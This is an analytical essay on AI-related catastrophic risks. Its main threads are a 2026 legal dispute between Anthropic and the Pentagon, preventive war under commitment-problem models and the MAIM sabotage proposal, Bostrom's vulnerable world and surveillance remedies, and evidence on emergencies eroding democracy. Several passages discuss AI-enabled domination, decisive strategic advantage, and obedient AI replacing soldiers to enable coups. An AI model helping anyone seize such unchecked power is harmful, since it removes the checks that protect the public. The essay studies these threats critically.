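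On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. A letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), called the Department's threats a "chilling abuse of government power". Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, described the declaration as a power play aimed at destroying the company. If these critics are right, the government abused its power without misusing AI, since it used only a procurement label in a dispute over who would control the AI.

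Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted illegally. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*) but barred the wider punishment.

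A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic restricted Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court in California, by contrast, had counted the government's aim heavily against it. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, read the law as aimed at subversion and deceit, and wrote that it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

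Both courts applied procurement law and the Constitution, and neither had to decide whether the two uses would be misuse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

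### Misuse without power, and power without misuse

The four tests fail because misuse is something a person does, while power concentration is a state that a society ends up in, so both can apply to the same case. A power grab that relies on AI will nearly always involve misuse, but in marginal cases one can occur without the other.

Some misuse is not an attempt to gain power. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent bombs by post because he hated modern technology, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. Neither was trying to govern anyone. Someone like them who used AI to start a plague could kill millions without gaining any power.

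Power can also become concentrated without misuse, most clearly through wealth, which Amodei lists as a separate danger. Suppose a few firms own the AI that does most of the world's work. They sell useful services at fair prices and pay their taxes, and after twenty years no government can risk displeasing them. Without anyone having used AI to hurt people, the firms' owners might hold as much unchecked power as a dictator.

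The owners would surely have lobbied, bought newspapers and funded friendly politicians along the way, but this wouldn't be misuse of AI just because the money came from AI. Rich people did all of that long before AI, and mostly within the law. If the source of the money made it misuse, the term would cover almost any political activity by a successful technology company. However, a firm that used its chatbot to turn millions of customers against a tax on its profits would be deliberately manipulating people with AI. Even if it had built its fortune without misuse, it would then be relying on misuse to protect it.

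## Can fear of a rival's dominance cause a war?

Fear of a rival's dominance can cause a war, at least in theory. A government that expects a rival to dominate its country within a few years may attack now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. The overlap here is between two events, because the prospect of domination causes the war, whereas a coup by robot army is a single event that is both misuse and a power grab. A government with enough missiles could start such a war because it believes domination is coming, even if the domination never happens and may not even be possible.

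What needs explaining is why two governments that know how costly a war would be don't make a deal instead.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

One reason rivals go to war is that each side has secrets and a motive to bluff. In February 1904 Japan's chief of staff estimated that his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Japan could not easily correct them, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast and a full explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. AI could create the same difficulty, because a state that proved it could break into a rival's military networks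 would also show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

The other answer is the *commitment problem*, which can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept. But no court or police force can enforce the promise, and as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know that it won't bind the rising state once that state is dominant.

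A small example shows how this leads to war. Two states, one rising and one declining, share a stream of benefits, such as territory and trade. This year's benefits are worth 1 and all later ones together are worth 5, for a total of 6. If the states fight, each loses 0.2 and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. If each has an even chance of winning today, each can expect 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 = 2.8 from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 3 each.

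Now suppose that the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year. The rising state can offer it all of this year's benefits, worth 1. After that, the rising state has no reason to give more than the declining state could get by fighting at the new odds, which is 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Peace is worth at most 1.3 to the declining state and war is worth 2.8, so it fights. More generally, if its chance of winning will fall to *q*, peace is worth at most 1 + 5*q* − 0.2, so it does better by fighting now whenever *q* is below 0.4.

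This assumes that the rising state will drive the hardest bargain it can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) also considers the most generous credible promise. Next year the rising state could get 0.9 × 5 − 0.2 = 4.3 by fighting, so it won't settle for less, which leaves at most 0.7 for the other side. Peace is then worth 1.7 to the other side, still less than it would get by fighting now. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. Here they would save 0.4, while the rising state's payoff from fighting grows by 1.5, from 2.8 to 4.3.

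Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later invasion. Reassurance about motives does little to help, because in the model the stronger state will later use its strength even though the two states understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy.

The speed of the change matters a great deal, because the two states can adjust their bargain a little at a time if power shifts slowly. Making war more destructive prevents it only if the damage is very large. If each side lost 1 instead of 0.2 by going to war, the declining state would still fight, because a state that would lose more than it gained by fighting next year will get nothing next year. The loss would have to reach 2, a third of everything at stake, before peace looked as good, though a nuclear war could easily be that destructive.

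Powell finds the same logic in models of coups and civil wars, where a faction that expects to lose its influence acts while it still has some. Generals who learned that the government planned to replace their soldiers with obedient machines might have a reason to stage a coup before the machines arrived.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the model doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, the winner takes everything permanently, so nobody needs promises afterwards. But a war that only set the rising state back by a year or two would leave the declining state facing the same choice again, after it had already suffered the losses of one war.

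### What AI would have to change

AI fits this model if it can cause a large, rapid shift in the balance of power. Writers on AI call the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough for one actor to take over the world. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among five catastrophic risks and calls it particularly plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

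The same list has a separate entry for people who use AGI to dominate the world. That risk is more closely related to preventive war than the paper suggests when it treats its five risks as resting on substantively different assumptions. Domination requires a decisive advantage, and preventive war requires a rival to believe that AI could give the other side one. Convincing evidence that AI will never provide such an advantage would make both less likely.

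Supporters of an AI race tend to ignore how the loser would react. *Against racing to AGI* models their view as a prisoner's dilemma. If only one state races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. Each state should therefore race whatever the other does. But if the state that is falling behind would bomb the leader, racing alone should score less than 4, and could easily be worse than mutual restraint.

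In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of a rival's dominance to restrain states. They call their proposal *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. This threat should deter states from making the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

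In the example, sabotage lets the declining state stop its chances from falling without the losses of a war. For the threat of sabotage to prevent war, rivals must be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development early enough to act. The sabotage must also do lasting damage without provoking a war. Critics question whether each of these conditions can be met.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on how rivals could monitor each other's progress in AI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, notes that governments can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She thinks the long, murky period before AGI is the most dangerous one, and would shorten it by developing AI quickly and fairly openly, so that rivals could follow each other's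 progress through published tests, computing capacity and electricity use. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks such outward signs alone could not show whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. He would add inspections and an accounting of who uses the most advanced chips, and for what.

The damage from an attack might not last, either. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, writes in the same collection that an attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, power stations or even researchers. So many targets would be hard to defend, but also hard to destroy. Many of the methods are cheap and hard to trace, which makes it difficult to deter them by threatening retaliation. Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what they could and put the technology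 to better use.

Several critics would rather make attacks pointless or unnecessary than threaten them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the AI industry to be resilient enough to ride out an attack. They draw on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made striking first less attractive. Resilience reduces what a rival can gain by attacking, but it doesn't improve the terms the rival expects to face later. A government convinced that it would be dominated might even attack sooner, before the defences were ready.

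Fearon's model suggests that the rising state could also reduce the risk of war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. The AI equivalent would be sharing technology, which Mueller lists as a possible inducement. But dictators can use obedient AI too, so a government that shared it to prevent a war might help a rival's rulers tighten their control at home.

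### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon argued in the RAND collection that AI probably won't shift military power enough to justify a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. In an age of conventional weapons, it would have needed a strong ally to resist a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares nuclear conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of annihilation, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a side with stronger conventional forces.

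To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads and destroy them almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

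Amodei is less confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a state with his imagined country of geniuses. AI might find ways to track submarines, for instance, or to manipulate the people who operate nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument but considers it fanciful. His case against a successful first strike seems strong, since the defender can keep adding decoys and new hiding places. It is less useful for predicting what frightened leaders will do, because fear of losing a deterrent can by itself make a state escalate early, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example.

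The following assumptions account for much of the disagreement.

| Source | Could rivals see a lead coming? | How large could the lead be? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Yes, early enough to sabotage it | Large enough for one state to dominate |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Rivals act on what they believe | Decisive for the sake of argument, though the paper later questions this |
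| Amodei | His doubts about deterrence don't depend on this | Perhaps large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence |
| Fearon's 2025 essay | Well enough for rivals to adapt their forces | Too small to conquer a nuclear-armed state |
| Kreps | Poorly, unless developers reveal more | Less important than uncertainty about it |
| Brundage | Not reliably without inspections | Modest by default, because other states will not be far behind |
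| Mueller | Not with much precision | Less important than what leaders believe |

Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a huge risk over a danger they can't measure.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged a preventive war over AGI unlikely. They found it more likely that a state would fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than that a rival would fight to prevent one.

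### How often do states attack for this reason?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power and accepted a serious risk of war because of it, but at first they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear combined with other causes to make war more likely, and Fearon thinks this is probably the usual pattern.

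A list of wars also leaves out the occasions when a declining power did not go to war. Britain let the United States overtake it without a fight. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to use force before the Soviet Union caught up, but no president ordered it.

Nuclear programmes are probably the closest precedent for AGI, because rivals could expect them to change the balance of power and had years to act. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nobody bombed any of their programmes before they succeeded. But governments have attacked other programmes that had not yet produced a bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. The Iraqi case illustrates Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection, since Saddam Hussein responded with a larger,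 secret programme.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps used statistics to study cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks and plans for attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, the one with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. From Washington's point of view, China meets all three conditions to some degree. However, the study includes plans that leaders dropped, so its results are partly about which states consider attacking. American officials considered a strike on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

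*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, offers an explanation for why preventive wars are rare. In Fearon's model, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts happen because a government decides to build something. If rivals can see the decision, they can keep the peace with a credible threat to attack, which gives the government good reason not to build. If they can't see it, a government may be tempted to build in secret, and a rival that suspects this may attack without proof. Their main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

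This is both the best argument for MAIM and the most serious problem with it. A visible bid for AI dominance might never happen, because everyone would expect rivals to attack it. But if AI progress is as hard to observe as Kreps believes, a state could mistakenly bomb a data centre that was designing medicines. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Better tools for sabotage might therefore lead to more attacks on states that are not seeking AI dominance.

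Past attacks on nuclear programmes are only a rough guide to whether fear of a rival's AI could cause a war. Most of the attackers were much stronger than their targets or had little reason to fear retaliation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which should make an attack by either on the other's AI industry less likely but much more dangerous. A nuclear programme also offers a state protection from invasion, whereas the people most worried about AGI expect it to give a state control over everyone else.

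### How war concentrates power

War can in turn concentrate power, because it gives governments reasons to take more of it, as a terrorist attack can. Fear of a rival may have the same effect before any fighting begins. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who believed that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises show how the belief that drives preventive war can also weaken checks on the executive, though they can't show what a real president would do.

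Governments have gone much further during actual wars. In May 1940 the British Parliament gave the government sweeping control over people's labour and property. It also kept postponing the general election, so the House of Commons elected in 1935 sat until 1945. In the United States, President Roosevelt signed an order in 1942 under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes. The Supreme Court upheld the policy two years later.

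Britain also shows that wartime power need not last. Voters removed Churchill's government within three months of Germany's surrender, and it left office peacefully. The government had depended on millions of soldiers and workers, who expected to go home and have a say in what happened next. Mass war has sometimes spread political power for that reason. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women, partly in recognition of their contribution to the First World War.

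A government that automated its army during a war would no longer be restrained afterwards by soldiers who want to go home.

Victory can also concentrate power abroad. After 1945 the Soviet Union used its position in eastern Europe to install communist governments that lasted for more than forty years, but other victors were strong enough to keep it from controlling the world. In the simple models of war, the winner takes everything permanently, but real winners seldom do. A war over AI would come closer to the models if it left one state with the only advanced systems and no surviving rival could rebuild. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, that would be very hard to achieve against a great power, and a state that tried might be ruined along with its enemy.

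### Where should a war against domination be counted?

If a state attacks because it fears a rival's AI, and millions die without either side gaining control of the other, the deaths belong under war. Sorting by first cause might put them under power concentration, because the prospect of domination led to the attack. But the rival's project might have failed, or its leaders might never have meant to dominate anyone. The war deaths would then be counted as part of the risk from a dictatorship that would never have existed.

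It makes more sense to treat the rival's expected dominance as a *risk factor*, a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. But if a ranking then lists the resulting risk only under war, a reader could conclude that unchecked power matters little by comparison, even when fear of it accounts for much of the war risk. Anyone who estimates the risk of war should therefore state how much of it comes from this fear.

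A state could also fight to keep a monopoly on AGI. If it destroys every foreign data centre that could compete with its own and then dictates terms to the rest of the world, it has both started a war and carried out a power grab. People die in the war, and the survivors can't recover their freedom because power is so concentrated. Sorting risks by their final event would count all of this as power concentration, even if the fighting killed a billion people.

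Aim and legality don't separate these two cases, just as they didn't separate misuse from power grabs. Both governments can say that they acted to avoid being dominated, and preventive war is usually illegal, as Mueller notes, whether the attacker is behind or ahead. The outcome separates the cases better, but it isn't known when the risks are ranked. And if the threatened state decides that a war would be hopeless and submits, the domination it feared happens without a war to count.

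## Do mass-casualty attacks lead to concentrated power?

Attacks that kill many people have often led governments to take more power, but that power has rarely been both lasting and unchecked. AI could change that by making far deadlier attacks possible, or by giving governments machines that can watch everyone afterwards.

Some writers go further and argue that if such attacks became easy, extreme central control would be the only thing that could save us.

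### A world that a few people could destroy

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the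 government banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would wonder why, and some would guess correctly.

Confiscating all the glass and batteries would be politically impossible until a few cities had been destroyed. Governments might then try it, with paid informants, police raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

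Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing things that almost everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so much that a few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

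A weapon that is destructive enough could end civilisation even if it is fairly hard to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions in that time, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Amodei fears that AI will create roughly this situation by talking untrained people through laboratory work.

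Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Global governance |
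| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance, with some enforcement at home |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to release | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

The mass-casualty attack belongs to type 1, and a war that begins because striking first pays belongs to type 2a.

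Bostrom rejects gentler remedies as inadequate. Halting all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic, while slowing the most dangerous research would only delay the danger. Deterrence doesn't work on people who are willing to die. That leaves policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state do it.

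He describes one form this might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and human officers look into anything suspicious. Covering the whole world could cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. A country that refused to join because it valued privacy would put everyone else at risk, so other countries would have grounds to complain.

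Preventing type 2a disasters requires something that can overrule states. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would be sufficient. Unless something could check that superpower's leaders, this possible remedy for misuse and war would be power concentration, which a typical ranking lists as a separate danger.

### The dangers of the remedy

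Bostrom says these remedies could go badly wrong. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no independent country would be left to show that something else worked better.

A surveillance system would take years to build, but warning of an attack might come only days ahead, so Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever later controlled the system could switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any use could reduce the danger. He adds that a system designed carefully in calm times might even make totalitarianism less likely, if it prevented a cruder one from being built in a panic.

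He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He considers the possibility of a black ball one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, which people must weigh against the reasons not to. He does not conclude that the world should build the panopticon.

### Justified control and opportunistic control

This argument is about what attacks would justify, which is a separate question from whether governments will use attacks to gain control. Bostrom also addresses the second question. He predicts that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would widely support the panopticon.

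A government might use an attack to justify powers that do nothing to prevent the next one. Governments might also never adopt strict controls, even if they are necessary. The superpowers, for example, both acknowledged the threat of nuclear annihilation but achieved only limited disarmament over decades.

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, but that an overreaction to it "could lead us down the road to an autocratic surveillance state". He doesn't estimate how likely this is. By calling the response an overreaction, he also assumes it would be out of proportion, but if Bostrom is right, a very harsh response might be proportionate to a bad enough threat.

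Even the panopticon Bostrom imagined needed large numbers of human officers. Obedient AI could replace them, and a terrorist threat would give the government a publicly acceptable reason to install it.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

Researchers have studied how governments used past attacks and emergencies, though these were on a much smaller scale. A *state of emergency* lets a government set aside some normal limits on its power. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the figure was 59%, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

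Lührmann and Rooney explain their method in a summary for general readers, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). More than 3,000 country experts contributed to the democracy ratings, which showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Lührmann and Rooney combined these with two sources of data on emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

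Serious erosion is rare, so even a 75% increase leaves the risk in any one year low. Fifty-four cases among 60 countries over 43 years is about 2 a year for every 100 democracies. If an emergency raised that to 3.5, more than 96 of every 100 democracies under emergency rule would still get through the year without serious erosion. Good Authority also reports an 86% rate of collapse, but only among democracies that had already declined significantly during an emergency.

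Turkey was one of the worst cases. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

It isn't clear, though, how much of the damage in such cases comes from the emergency. Erdoğan's critics had accused him of authoritarian rule for years before the coup attempt, and a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney recognise this in their title by comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but can also make a patient worse. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, an earlier work by Rooney, adds that emergency powers give leaders an incentive to invite crises, in which case the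 wish for power would come before the crisis.

Many of these emergencies also had nothing to do with terrorism. The examples in Good Authority include a struggle over the legislature in Venezuela and street protests in the Philippines. The study is therefore some evidence about what may happen after a government declares an emergency, but much weaker evidence about what happens after an attack.

### From attacks to emergencies

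The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020). They found that more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and that government repression generally rose substantially after the declaration.

Governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, which Bjørnskov and Voigt attribute to governments believing that voters dislike such declarations. This fits poorly with Bostrom's prediction of eager public support, but he was imagining ruined cities, whereas most terrorist attacks kill few people.

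Together, the two studies support the idea that attacks lead to emergencies, and that emergencies weaken democracy. But neither study measured the whole sequence, and their samples differ. An increase in repression is also far less extreme than permanent rule by a small group.

Constitutions may affect how harshly governments respond to attacks. In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to increase repression after attacks if the constitution gave them more discretion in an emergency. Many of those governments were already autocratic, so the finding is about harsher rule rather than the loss of democracy. But their later article, *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), reports that attacks themselves drive government responses, while counterterrorism laws and constitutional constraints do not. It is therefore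 uncertain how much protection a well-drafted constitution offers.

Counting declared emergencies also misses governments that gain similar powers without declaring one. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government under Narendra Modi issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree, and it passed severe restrictions on civil liberties in the name of counterterrorism. Illegality doesn't reliably identify the dangerous cases either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classifies only 115 of 853 declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful.

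### Surveillance after 11 September 2001

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* finds no robust body of theory or evidence for the common claim that terrorism causes democratic decline. It proposes three possible routes: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that emergency powers matter less than the other two.

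The United States after 2001 fits the second route best. The attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people. Three days later President George W. Bush declared a state of emergency, as the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies recounts, and presidents of both parties kept renewing it for more than two decades. The larger change came through ordinary legislation and secret orders. In October Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to search and to collect records. Only one senator voted against it. That month Bush also secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international communications without a warrant.

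The NSA later relied on the PATRIOT Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed this to the public in 2013. In January 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An attack had therefore helped the government gain a power that, on this evidence, did little to prevent further attacks.

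Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, fourteen years after the attacks. It kept another programme, authorised in 2008, that lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages, including those with Americans, from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed that programme in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Some of the new power therefore lasted, but it was always subject to checks. Journalists exposed it, courts ruled on it, and voters removed the president's party from the White House in 2008. A less scrupulous government could still use the powers that remain.

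### Democracies that recovered or never declared an emergency

Other democracies have responded in very different ways. France declared an emergency after gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. The emergency lasted nearly two years, and parliament wrote some of its powers into ordinary law before it ended, but the 2017 elections took place normally. Spain declared no emergency after bombs on Madrid trains killed more than 190 people in March 2004. It held a general election three days later, and the government lost.

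Even harsh emergency rule can end. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. She called an election in 1977, lost it and left office. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators climbed fences to get in and voted the decree down within hours, while many of the soldiers held back.

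The number of people an attack kills is a poor guide to how much it concentrates power. The Reichstag fire of February 1933 killed nobody, but the next day Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany until 1945. The intentions of leaders and the strength of institutions seem to matter more.

No study, however, includes an attack that killed millions. Covid-19 is the nearest comparison by death toll. During its first wave in the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency, and most democracies later gave up the special powers. But after the deliberate release of a virus, a government could truthfully say that the attackers might strike again, and use that as a reason to keep its powers, perhaps for as long as the technology to make such a virus existed.

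If Yoon's soldiers had been obedient machines, the legislators might never have reached the chamber, so the historical record probably understates how dangerous a future emergency could be.

### Are small groups really becoming more dangerous?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common claim that guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking let small groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, that heavier weapons need big support teams, and that damage by small actors shows no strong trend.

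This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the trend is already visible. It is weaker against Amodei's argument that AI will supply the expertise small groups have always lacked. If small groups couldn't use heavy weapons because they lacked a big support team, software that can replace the team removes that obstacle, and the past trend is little guide to the future.

Hanson also cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that some extreme but unlikely scenarios support more government and others support less, and that it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He thinks Bostrom should have looked as hard for new dangers in stronger governance as for new benefits.

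Even if Hanson is right about the trend, attacks could still help leaders concentrate power. The Reichstag fire and the 11 September attacks both led to a greater expansion of state power than their death tolls would suggest, and neither required a new weapon. Hanson's evidence is relevant to whether extreme control would be justified, but barely relevant to whether someone will seek it.

Some critics would rely on better defences instead of surveillance. Cheap vaccines, good masks and cleaner indoor air might make an engineered pathogen survivable. Bostrom can reply that his hypothesis concerns technologies for which such defences fail, but the case for surveillance then depends largely on how many of those technologies exist. Factories also have to produce a defence and people have to use it, whereas a pathogen spreads by itself, which is why Amodei expects attackers in biology to keep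 an advantage for now.

A further objection is that a world government strong enough to prevent mass killing would be strong enough to commit it. Its rulers would want to stay in power, and might suppress dissent and any invention that threatened them. They might also keep dangerous weapons for themselves. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority could hold a nuclear arsenal as insurance against states that tried to break out. A government with the power to solve a problem may also lack the will to solve it, as the many countries that subsidise fossil fuels show.

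These objections are strong against the full panopticon but weaker against limited measures, which Bostrom suggests starting with. His examples include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

### Could repression create more attackers?

So far, repression has followed attacks. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that repression can also lead to attacks. He named the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilisation to invade.

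Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would like to destroy civilisation. If so, surveillance meant to stop them could create a vicious circle in which heavier policing drifts towards totalitarian rule, totalitarian rule gives more people apocalyptic motives, and the added threat seems to justify still heavier policing.

A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for more research. The best-known examples don't fit well, since Aum Shinrikyo recruited in democratic Japan, and Theodore Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins were Americans. However, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. That could mean repression provokes attackers, but countries in the middle of a terrorist campaign are also the most likely to have declared an emergency.

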